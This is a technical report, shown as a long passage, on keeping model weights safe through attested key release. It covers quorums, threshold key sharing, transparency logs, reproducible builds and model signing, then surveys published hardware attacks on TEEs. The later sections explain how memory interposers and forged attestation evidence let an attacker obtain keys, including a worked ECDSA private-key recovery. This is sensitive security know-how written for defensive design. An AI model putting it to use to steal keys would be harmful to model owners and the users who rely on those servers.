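A system can require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of people or services who must agree, to release a key or to change the release policy. The two requirements protect against different attacks. For example, five holders might each check the evidence against a policy that one administrator can edit. Someone who steals that administrator's password can then change the policy to approve a malicious program, and all five holders will follow it and send their shares.

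| | One administrator can change the policy | Several people must approve a change |
|---|---|---|
| One broker holds the key | The attacker needs the administrator's account or the broker | The attacker needs several approvers or the broker |
| Several holders have shares | The attacker needs only the administrator's account | The attacker needs several approvers or several holders |

Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys, uses both kinds of quorum. In Turnkey's *Manifest sets and share sets*, a "manifest set" of people approves the software and its configuration, and a "share set" releases the key. The example is a company with three engineers in the first group and three security staff in the second, with two approvals needed from each:

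1. Two engineers review the new version's program hash, arguments and settings, and sign them.
2. The TEE starts. Its own software refuses to run a version without enough signatures, so someone who controls the surrounding servers cannot skip the vote.
3. Two of the security staff check the TEE's evidence, encrypt their shares to its temporary public key and send them.
4. The TEE rebuilds the key and starts the application.

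An attacker with one engineer's laptop cannot approve new software, and one share reveals nothing about the key. The same people may approve software and hold shares, but a thief who compromised two of them could approve a program and release the key to it. According to Turnkey's *Quorum deployments*, when Turnkey deploys its own software, each operator also builds the program independently and compares the result with the measurement in the evidence before sending a share.

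In Lit Protocol's new system, described in *On-Chain KMS*, a public blockchain stores the list of approved software, and several of Lit's signers must approve each change. Phala's key service reads the list and releases keys only to servers whose operating system, application and hardware are all on it. An attacker who steals one signer's key cannot add a program to the list, but releasing a key requires no quorum, so the key service remains a single target.

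The key service also relies on another server to read the result of the vote from the blockchain. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* warns that a malicious server could report a false list and get the key service to accept unapproved software. Phala recommends checking several independent servers, requiring at least two thirds of the signers to approve each change, and imposing a delay after the vote so that others can spot a malicious entry before it takes effect. These measures protect only operators who turn on the blockchain check, which Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes as optional.

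The delay can hurt the owner if a program already on the list turns out to have a flaw. According to Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*, every authorisation change, including a removal, goes through the vote and the delay, so an attacker can keep requesting the key with the flawed program until the delay ends. For model weights, it would be safer to delay only additions and let any one approver suspend an entry immediately. A careless or malicious approver could then stop new servers from starting, but could not expose the weights.

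### Independent and common failures

The benefit of splitting a key depends on how likely the holders are to fail together. Suppose that five holders have shares, that any three can release the key, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The chance that the attacker compromises at least three holders is:

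10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

Now add a 2% chance that the attacker can forge evidence that every holder accepts. The attacker then doesn't need to compromise any holder, because all of them send their shares voluntarily. The total becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With a 2% common failure |
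|---|---|---|
| Five holders with full copies | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| One holder | 5% | 6.9% |
| Five holders, three needed | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Seven holders, four needed | 0.02% | 2.0% |

Requiring three of five holders to release the key, instead of relying on one, cuts the risk by more than two thirds. Requiring four of seven barely changes it further, because forged evidence, a failure common to all holders, already accounts for about 95% of the remaining risk. At that point, the owner should work on preventing forged evidence instead of adding holders.

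Holders can fail together if they use the same verifier code. The flaw in the dcap-qvl library, which let an attacker pass off a fake Intel quoting enclave as genuine, would have affected every holder that used the library. Phala wrote dcap-qvl to replace an existing verifier, and zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* left both the library and much of the key service for later review. Holders can reduce this risk by using different verifiers, provided that the number sharing any one verifier is below the threshold t. With five holders and a threshold of three, at most two can use the same verifier, so the group needs at least three verifiers.

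Using different verifiers does not help if the attacker has extracted a genuine attestation key from a chip, because the signature on the forged evidence is then valid and every correct verifier accepts it. In the TEE.fail attack, forged evidence passed the checks of Automata, a verification service used on 11 blockchains, and *Physical integrity* notes that any project that relied on those checks alone was exposed to the same forgery. Some projects had other protections, such as lists of permitted network addresses. Holders of a weight key could likewise require something that the chip vendor does not certify, such as that the processor is on the owner's list of machines.

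A weakness in the protocol also affects all the holders. EigenAI's and Phala's key services both use attested TLS, a family of protocols in which Sardar and colleagues found relay and diversion attacks. If an implementation has such a flaw, an attacker can repeat the attack on each holder until they have enough shares.

The holders' machines may also share weaknesses. A forum post, *Debunking TEE FUD*, suggests dividing a secret between Intel and AMD TEEs so that breaking one vendor's technology is not enough to recover it. This protects the stored shares, but the server that receives them still has a processor from one vendor, and an attacker who can forge that vendor's evidence can collect them. The number of holders also doesn't matter much if they share hardware. Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026) tested threshold signing inside TEEs with up to 40 participants on four physical hosts.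 That is reasonable for measuring performance, but in production, an attacker who broke into one host could threaten about ten shares at once.

### The whole key on the receiving server

With any threshold scheme, the server that runs the model still needs the data key. It has to decrypt terabytes of weights with a fast cipher such as AES-GCM, which requires the complete key. Threshold decryption keeps the long-term private key divided, but it outputs the complete data key.

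The holders could in principle avoid sending the data key by encrypting the weights directly with ElGamal and jointly decrypting each piece. For two terabytes of weights in 32-byte pieces, each holder would compute 62.5 billion partial results every time a server started. This would achieve little, because the weights the attacker wants would still end up unencrypted on the server.

Splitting the key therefore protects it only until it is released. After that, an attacker who can read the receiving TEE's memory gets the same weights whether the key came from one broker or several. Spreading the weights themselves over several hosts is a separate measure.

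A threshold does help against attacks on the people and companies that hold the key. A dishonest employee at one holder cannot release the key alone. A government would have to compel several holders to disclose their shares, which is difficult if they are in different countries. But if the server that runs the model is in that government's jurisdiction, the government can instead try to compel the company that operates the server.

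### Delay and outages

Threshold operations take longer than a request to one broker. Lit Protocol's *MPC Threshold Wallets Revisited* mentions signatures taking one or two seconds or more, which can be too long for someone waiting to make a payment. But a server needs 200 seconds to load two terabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes per second, so two more seconds for the key would hardly be noticeable.

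People approve releases much more slowly than automated checks do. If three people had to approve every release in the earlier example of 1,000 servers, with about 33 restarts a day, they would give about 100 approvals a day between them and would probably stop reading what they approve. Holders of a key for a large service therefore need to automate their checks and reserve human approval for changes to the policy.

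Turnkey reduces the work in another way: once a TEE has the key, it can forward the whole key to a new TEE that runs the same approved version. According to *qos_core 0.7.0*, the documentation for the underlying software, the first TEE checks, among other things, that the new one belongs to the same operator's cloud account, so an identical TEE run by an attacker does not qualify. Human holders are needed again only for a new version. Until then, however, an attacker who can forge evidence has to get it past only one running TEE instead of several holders.

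A threshold scheme can make the key more available as well as safer. If each holder is offline 1% of the time, at least three of five can respond about 99.999% of the time, compared with 99% for a single broker. If all five were needed, availability would fall to about 95%. As with theft, these figures assume that the holders fail independently, which they will not if they all use the same cloud region.

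Permanent loss is more serious than an outage. If three of five holders lose their shares, the remaining two cannot recover the key. Keeping a full copy as insurance would recreate the single target that the scheme was meant to remove, so it would be safer to give additional shares to people who keep them offline.

### Refreshing the shares

An attacker who steals one share this year and another next year can eventually reach the threshold. To prevent this, the holders can replace their shares without changing the secret. They add a random line that passes through zero, such as 3x in the first example:

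| | Old share | Added | New share (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Holder 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Holder 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The new shares from holders 1 and 3 still give the secret, because 10 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 28, which leaves 11. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets 10 × 16 + 8 × 1 = 168, which leaves 15 instead of 11. In practice, each holder contributes part of the random line so that no one knows all of it, and every holder must erase their old share, including any backups.

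Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from replacing the root key, which is necessary if someone may have obtained the whole key. In their design, both keys work for a transition period while applications re-encrypt their data, and then the servers destroy the old key. For model weights, the owner would also have to choose a new data key and encrypt the whole model again.

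## What do transparency logs and reproducible builds add?

A release policy lists approved software by hash, but approvers cannot learn anything about a program from its hash alone. Requiring several people to approve each change helps only if at least one of them can find out what program the new hash identifies. Reproducible builds and two related methods connect a hash to readable source code. A transparency log publicly records every approved hash, so nobody can approve a program in secret.

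### From source code to a measurement

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source code with the same tools always produces the same file, bit for bit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how parties who don't trust each other can use this. One party builds the program and publishes it, and the others build it too and compare their results with the published file. If the files match, nobody added anything during or after compilation, unless they tampered with the tools that everyone used.

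Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible. A compiler may write the date into the file, or a script may download whichever version of a library is newest. Building software for a TEE often takes three steps (compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging the image for the TEE), and all three have to be reproducible. Anyone checking the build also needs all the build tools and about as much computing power as the original builder, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026). That paper explores an alternative, a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler turned this source code into this file, which others can check without rebuilding the software.

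If a build isn't reproducible, a reviewer can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest BinDiff, which finds matching and differing functions in two compiled programs. The reviewer must then judge the differences, and even a tiny one can be dangerous. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an insider who alters a bootloader to compare only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. The bootloader still passes ordinary tests, but the insider needs only about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, rather than about 2^256, to make a malicious startup file that it accepts. One computer can easily make that many attempts.

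A third method is to run the build inside a TEE, which signs a record of what went in and what came out. For source code S, build configuration C and finished program B, *Attestable Audit* (2026) defines the record as:

d = (H(S), H(C), meas(B))

The TEE puts H(d) into its evidence. Anyone who has d can check the signature and learn that source code with the hash H(S) produced a program with the measurement meas(B). The source code and the program can both stay secret.

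*Kettle* (2026), which presents an attested build system, describes the trade-off between reproducible and attested builds. Reproducible builds require very little trust but a lot of rebuilding, while attested builds avoid the rebuilding but require trust in the TEE hardware and its certificates. Somebody also has to check the build system itself, so Kettle's developers make each of its releases reproducible. Outsiders can then rebuild that one tool instead of every program it compiles.

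An attacker who can forge TEE evidence could also forge a build record. This adds little risk when the key broker trusts the same hardware, because the attacker could use forged evidence to request the key directly. A backdoor in the source code is a bigger worry, since none of the three methods stops it.

### How a transparency log works

In a log of approved software, each entry might contain a measurement, the hash of the source code, a version number and the owner's signature. Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. With four entries, a to d, and ‖ again joining two pieces of data, the tree is:

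- Bottom level: h_a = H(a), h_b = H(b), h_c = H(c) and h_d = H(d)
- Middle level: h_ab = H(h_a ‖ h_b) and h_cd = H(h_c ‖ h_d)
- Root: R_4 = H(h_ab ‖ h_cd)

The log's operator signs the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so one short signature covers the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log without revealing the others. To prove that the log includes c, the operator supplies h_d and h_ab. The checker hashes c, computes H(h_ab ‖ H(h_c ‖ h_d)) and compares the result with the signed root.

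The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes up:

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the operator adds entries e and f, which makes the new root:

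R_6 = H(R_4 ‖ h_ef)

A checker who remembers R_4 needs only h_ef to recompute R_6. If the operator had altered or removed b, hashing R_4 with h_ef would not give the new root. Proofs between trees of other sizes may need more hashes, but they are still about as short as inclusion proofs.

A dishonest log operator can still keep two trees, giving the key broker one that contains a malicious build and everyone else one that doesn't. This attack is called a split view. Every signature and proof is valid in both trees, but readers of the log can expose the operator by comparing the roots they have received. An operator who controls what they receive may be able to prevent that comparison.

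Witnesses make a split view harder to create. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps a record of the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The key broker and the log's other readers ignore any root that lacks enough witness signatures. If there are n witnesses and each root needs t signatures, two conflicting roots need 2t signatures, so at least 2t − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough for a split view. A threshold of four raises that minimum to three.

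Witnesses don't judge the entries. That job belongs to monitors, who read the log and look for entries that shouldn't be there.

### A broker that consults the log

A key broker can make the log part of its release policy. The server sends an inclusion proof along with its evidence, and the broker works through these steps:

1. Check the evidence and take the measurement m from it.
2. Check the signatures of the log operator and the witnesses on a recent root.
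3. Check that the proof connects the entry for m to that root.
4. Check that m is also on the owner's list of accepted measurements.
5. Send the key.

The fourth step matters because an operator will log a malicious build as readily as an honest one. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), logging an entry makes it discoverable but does not guarantee that it is valid.

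Under this rule, someone who steals an administrator's password and approves a malicious program must also publish the program's hash. That administrator must not be able to switch the rule off, so the owner could build it into the measured software of a broker that runs in a TEE.

Publishing the hash does not stop the theft. The attacker can log the program, request the key moments later and send two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. A monitor who reads the log once a day may find the entry only after the weights are gone. The owner can then block further key releases, look for the culprit and warn others, but cannot recall the stolen copy.

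A waiting period, like the one Phala recommends after a vote, would prevent some of these thefts. The broker could enforce it by requiring an inclusion proof for a root that the witnesses signed at least two days earlier. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait, unless the owner lets several people jointly waive the delay.

### Recording releases as well as approvals

A log of approved software lists the programs that could receive the key. A log of key releases lists the servers that did receive it, with the time, the measurement, the processor's identifier and the version of the policy. The two logs help with different attacks:

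| Event | Log of approved software | Log of key releases |
|---|---|---|
| An insider approves a malicious build | An entry that matches no planned build | A release to that build |
| An attacker starts an old, flawed build that is still approved | Nothing new | A release that matches no planned restart |
| An attacker forges evidence | Nothing new | A release, possibly to an unfamiliar processor |
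| An attacker copies the wrapping key from the broker's memory | Nothing new | Nothing |

An intruder with administrator rights can make an ordinary private log of decryptions useless by deleting the relevant lines. If the broker instead uses a witnessed log and waits for an inclusion proof before sending each key, the intruder can't remove the record afterwards.

The number of entries is manageable. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers that each restart once a month, the broker would add 12,000 entries a year, and a program could match them against the restart records. If the entries were public, competitors could work out how many servers the owner runs. To avoid this, the owner could keep the entries private and publish only one root a day.

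### Apple's log

Apple, Meta and Google have published software or measurements so that outsiders can check their confidential computing systems. They built these systems mainly to protect users' data, not model weights. In Apple's and Meta's AI services, the user's phone withholds their data until the server proves that it runs logged software, much as a key broker withholds the key to model weights until attestation succeeds.

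Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a cloud service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Devices send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software, according to Apple, quoted by Willison (2024). Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production version for inspection. The deadline is 90 days after the image enters the log, or when the relevant software updates become available if that is sooner, according to Apple's text as reposted on ComputerBase.

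Apple gives researchers a virtual lab and a security guide, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. It has released source code only for certain components, such as attestation and logging, so outsiders can analyze the finished programs but can't rebuild the whole system from source.

For up to 90 days, the log may contain the hash of a program that nobody outside Apple can examine. The log is still a reasonable deterrent for a privacy service, because researchers will eventually get the program and Apple can't deny having run it. A model owner who relied on the same schedule could lose the weights about three months before an outsider could spot the malicious code.

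### WhatsApp's log and its audit

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries in TEEs, and Cloudflare keeps the system's log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the log in a footnote as a simple list maintained by a third party, rather than a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs each new hash, and the phone checks the signature.

Hess and colleagues explained the weakness of this design. Cloudflare signs a series of numbered snapshots, called epochs, and at the time of the audit nothing tied one epoch to the next. Cloudflare could show one reader a hash for a given epoch and later show another reader a different hash for the same epoch. To notice, the two readers would have to compare every epoch. Hess and colleagues proposed including the previous epoch's digest in the next one, where D is the log's digest, T the new entry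 and X the epoch number:

D_(X+1) = H(D_X ‖ T_(X+1))

Two readers who agree on the latest digest would then agree on the whole history. Meta left the issue unresolved. It replied that an attack would already require two companies to work together, and that future versions would add cryptographic verification.

The audit also found three mistakes in how Meta's software used the log:

- The WhatsApp app did not check which of several logs a proof came from. An engineer could have added a malicious image to a test log that nobody monitored, and the app would have accepted it.
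- Proofs never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old image with a known flaw.
- One check inside the TEE could fail without stopping the main program from starting.

Meta fixed all three mistakes, but the developers of a key broker could easily make them too. The first would leave the broker requiring inclusion in a log that no monitor reads.

Meta's updated paper describes expiry periods of weeks for the base system and months for models. Meta also publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and each signature on the list is valid for 24 hours. A dishonest host could therefore keep presenting an old list for up to a day after Meta revokes a program. A day is long enough to copy a large model several times at the speed in the earlier example.

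Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducible images a high-severity problem. Meta responded by automating its builds and recording where each component came from, which makes it harder for one engineer to make a change unnoticed. Outsiders still couldn't rebuild the images. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes full reproducibility as a remaining challenge.

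The audit judged the system by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. That standard makes some sense for messages, because discovering the code protects everything users send afterwards, but much less for weights, because the first successful theft takes the whole model.

### Google's firmware

Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, but outsiders can't reproduce it from source code. They can confirm that the published file produces the measurement in a machine's attestation evidence, and they can disassemble the file. They still have to trust Google, or their own analysis of the binary, to rule out a hidden change like the four-byte comparison in the bootloader.

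*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* reported in 2024 that Intel's TDX module was open source, well documented and reproducible, while AMD had published firmware source code without basic documentation. A model owner who wants to trace every part of a measurement back to source code may therefore have to choose hardware and a cloud company that make this possible.

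Oak, Google's open-source confidential computing project, builds its own software with automated builders that sign a statement of how they built each program. One runs on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and another on Google Cloud. If a program builds reproducibly, an intruder who tampers with one builder will produce a file that doesn't match the other's.

### Readers for a proprietary serving stack

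Outside researchers have a reason to read Apple's and Meta's logs, since millions of people use the services and both companies encourage researchers to report flaws. A log for a proprietary serving stack has a smaller audience, because a theft would hurt the model's owner rather than outsiders, and outsiders would see only hashes of programs they can't obtain. Even Meta logs only hashes of its models and system prompts and, according to Hess and colleagues, shows the contents only to contracted reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

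The log's most useful reader is probably the owner's security team, which can spot an unplanned build without understanding the program. The team needs to be independent of the people who approve builds, or one insider could add an entry and ignore the alarm. Hess and colleagues recommended a similar division for Meta, in which one engineer is responsible for the change and a security representative from another team confirms that the hash came from the automated build.

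The cloud company may also want to inspect the software, particularly if it has promised customers that their prompts stay private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend either sharing the source code among the parties or publishing it. They also advise keeping secrets out of the program that loads the model, so the owner could publish at least that program.

An outside auditor could read code that has to remain secret and sign a statement about its hash. The build record in *Attestable Audit* would then connect that hash to the measurement in the log, without giving the program to anyone who checks the record. Everyone else would rely on the auditor's skill and honesty.

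The 2024 framework suggests that a company could release a program first and publish a signed promise to have it audited by a certain date, so that the review doesn't delay an urgent fix. But if the software receives a weight key, the owner should wait until the audit is finished before adding the measurement to the policy, because finding a problem later can't undo a theft.

### Signing the model

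A measurement usually identifies the software that loads a model, not the model itself. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes how a publisher signs a list of cryptographic hashes, one for each file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Anyone with the publisher's public key can confirm who published the model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

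The format of such a list matters. For WhatsApp's log, Meta hashed each file in a model's directory and then hashed the results together in alphabetical order of filename, but left out the names. Hess and colleagues showed that an insider could rename the files without changing the overall hash and get the server to load a file that reviewers had dismissed as unused. They rated the severity as low, and Meta didn't change the format. A signed list that includes the filenames would prevent the swap.

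In attested key release, a server could check the model's signature after decrypting the weights. This would detect a model substituted by an impostor key broker. It would also detect altered weights encrypted by an attacker who had obtained the data key. AES-GCM can't detect that change because the attacker used the right key. An older version of the model would still pass the signature check, since its signature remains valid.

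The signature does not keep the weights secret. It contains no conditions for releasing a key, and a stolen copy passes the signature check just as the original does. A thief could use the signature to convince a buyer that the weights are genuine. An owner who signs a model still needs a release policy, such as a Weight Custody Manifest, to specify which servers may decrypt it.

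## What happens when the host hardware is compromised?

A thief can obtain the data key even when the release policy, the group of key holders and the public log all work as designed. All three rely on what a processor reports about itself, and those reports are reliable only if the processor's secrets have not leaked.

An attacker who can read a TEE's memory can steal whatever is on that server. The broker has still followed its policy, because the TEE is genuine and its evidence is true. If an attacker steals the attestation key (AK), they can sign false evidence and the broker will send the data key to an unprotected machine.

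### Why forged evidence is worse

In a normal release, the TEE answers the broker's nonce n with its public key pk and the signature Sign(AK, (m, h)), where m is the measurement and h = H(n, pk). Someone who has stolen AK can produce the same kind of answer on an ordinary laptop, using their own public key pk_A and a copied measurement m that the broker accepts:

Sign(AK, (m, H(n, pk_A)))

The broker finds a fresh nonce, an approved measurement, a matching public key and a valid signature whose certificates chain to the chip vendor. It replies with Seal(pk_A, D), which the attacker decrypts to get the data key D. Channel binding stops a relay because the attacker can't change what an honest TEE signs, but it doesn't stop this attack because the attacker produces the signature.

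Forged evidence also defeats most of the release policy. In the earlier example, the broker relies on the evidence to check every rule except the expiry date, which it checks against its own clock. The rules that rely on evidence cover software, firmware, debugging and the GPU. The attacker also needs the encrypted weights, which a malicious host already stores.

Reading memory exposes one server at a time, and only while the secret is in use. An attacker who steals the attestation key (AK) can sign evidence on any computer, for every model whose policy accepts that type of processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that evidence from a hosting company's server looks the same as evidence from a machine in an attacker's garage. The vendor can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

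The difference is smaller if the policy accepts any processor of the right type, because an attacker can then divert the data key to a genuine TEE of their own and read the key from its memory. But they would have to repeat the memory attack for each new key, whereas they could reuse a stolen AK.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues stole a key of this kind from a current Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and used it to record the traffic between the processor and memory. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. According to *Physical integrity*, the attack took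 about 15 minutes.

The attack requires control of the host's software as well as physical access. The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for its TEEs, so the researchers modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. An outsider would struggle to get both kinds of access, but the company that runs a server already has both.

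#### Encryption that repeats itself

Chuang and colleagues did not have to break the cipher that protects the memory. They exploited the fact that it is deterministic. The stored ciphertext c depends only on the processor's memory key K_m, the address a and the data x:

c = E(K_m, a, x)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory module receives the same ciphertext twice. Someone watching the connection can see when a value repeats, even though they can't decrypt it.

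This is especially dangerous when a program signs something. ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, needs a new secret number k for each signature. To save time, a program can prepare a table of intermediate results and then work through k a few bits at a time, fetching the entry that matches those bits. An observer who recorded the ciphertexts when the program filled the table can recognise them later. Here is an example with invented ciphertexts:

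| Bits of k | Ciphertext of the matching entry |
|---|---|
| 00 | 5e |
| 01 | b2 |
| 10 | 09 |
| 11 | d7 |

If the program fetches b2 and then d7, k is 0111 in binary, which is 7.

Knowing k is enough to work out the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. If d is the private key, z the hash of the signed message and q a fixed prime, then:

s = (z + r × d) ÷ k (mod q)

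Anyone who knows k can rearrange this:

d = (s × k − z) ÷ r (mod q)

With toy values of q = 17, z = 3, r = 4 and s = 13, the result is (13 × 7 − 3) ÷ 4 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17, so the private key is 5. Real keys are far larger, but Chuang and colleagues still needed to observe only one signing operation.

Programmers often protect keys with constant-time code, which takes equally long to run whatever the key is but does not hide repeated ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a probe on the memory connection.

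#### Intel's certification key

Intel certifies each server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), the PCK certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the server's evidence. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign any evidence they liked for TDX or for SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs. According to *Physical integrity*, their forged TDX evidence passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate", even though its measurements were nonsensical.

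The machine the researchers attacked also had that status, so a policy requiring the newest firmware would not have excluded it. Intel told them that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption.

The PCK was inside an SGX enclave. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX on later server processors. Moving the key would help against this attack only if the new location does not rely on memory encrypted in the same way.

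#### Borrowed GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. Only the CPU's evidence ties a GPU to a particular server. The researchers could forge that evidence, which let them present genuine GPU evidence from a different computer as their own.

The researchers tested this on two applications built with Phala's dstack: a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The second test, the closest in the study to a real model-serving system, shows that users could send prompts to an unprotected server that appeared confidential. The researchers do not report taking a weight key from a key broker, but a broker that relied on the same CPU and GPU evidence would have had no basis for refusing them one.

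They also attacked BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets. *Physical integrity* notes that the attack was on a non-production copy of BuilderNet.

#### Secret Network's master key

Chuang and colleagues also stole another secret without forging evidence. All validators on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts, share one master key inside SGX enclaves. The researchers used the interposer to extract a node's private key for ECDH, a method by which two parties agree on a shared secret, and with it they obtained the master key. They did not need the PCK or to attack the enclave that signs evidence, so better protection for attestation keys would not have prevented the theft.

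A model server might be vulnerable in the same way. The TEE decrypts the broker's sealed reply with its temporary private key sk. If sk is an elliptic-curve key, this calculation resembles the one in Secret Network's enclave. An attacker who recorded the sealed reply and recovered sk could decrypt D. This is an inference from the Secret Network result, which did not involve model weights.

The method is much less suited to reading the weights themselves. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes it as building a dictionary of ciphertexts for data with few likely values. AES encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight two-byte weights. Eight weights have far too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary, so a thief with this equipment would look for keys instead.

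### WireTap

TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack, which was disclosed four weeks earlier, on 30 September 2025. WireTap used the same kind of passive interposer on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted SGX's attestation key. *Physical integrity* reports that this took under 45 minutes.

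The researchers demonstrated WireTap against four blockchain networks. They joined Secret Network's test network with forged evidence, which the network accepted as valid, and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets. Among the published attacks described here, this is the clearest demonstration of attested key release failing, because a working system gave its most important secret to a machine that should not have had it. The secret protected contracts instead of model weights, but a key broker makes the same decision on the same kind of evidence.

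### BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail and WireTap only observe memory traffic. Other attacks interfere with memory so that the processor writes data to the wrong place or reads old data.

BadRAM (2024) uses a memory module that misreports its size. A small chip on each module reports the module's capacity to the processor when the server starts, and SecurityWeek describes how the attacker alters that chip. If a 64 GB module reports 128 GB, the processor has two addresses for every memory cell, 64 GB apart. It may protect one address as part of a TEE while leaving the other open to the attacker.

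The data behind the second address is still encrypted, but the attacker can copy a block of ciphertext and put it back later. The processor then decrypts the old block without detecting that it is out of date. De Meulemeester and Wilke report in *BadRAM* that the attack costs about $10 in total, requires one-time physical access to the module, and completely breaks SEV-SNP's attestation.

Intel's TDX and the newer server version of SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at startup, and AMD added a similar check in firmware. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's attestation evidence shows whether the check has finished, so an owner can make its completion a condition of key release.

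Battering RAM (2025) evades those checks. Its interposer leaves addresses unchanged while the server starts, then creates duplicates once the server is running. KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, says the interposer cost less than €50 and extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. The attack works on DDR4 but is impractical on DDR5 because DDR5's command signals were redesigned.

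De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found another way to interfere with DDR5. Their interposer drops selected writes without alerting the processor, so the old data stays in memory and the processor later reads it as if it were new. On Intel TDX, they used this to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation evidence. The attack also affects SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. It requires control of the server as well as the interposer, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

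DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory connection, but DDRop uses a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

| Attack | Main targets | Equipment cost | Time or access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | One-time access to a memory module | Broke attestation |
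| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Extracted an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Interposer in place while the server runs | Extracted protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Extracted Intel's certification key and other private keys |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Low, according to its developers | Minutes to install the interposer | Forged TDX evidence |

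Stronger memory encryption could prevent most of these attacks if it produced a different ciphertext on every write and let the processor detect old data. Intel's original SGX for personal computers did both, but Chuang and colleagues note that Intel dropped both features while raising SGX's protected memory limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. A two-terabyte model is about 4,000 times the old limit. De Meulemeester and Wilke list Intel, AMD and Arm as having abandoned the stronger approach. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

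### Forged AMD evidence without physical access

In May 2026, Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys using software alone, so an attacker may not have to open the server. The attack works on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

The secret they extracted is a seed that gives each firmware version its own attestation key. In simplified form, the processor starts with the seed S_255 and hashes it repeatedly:

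S_(i−1) = H(S_i)

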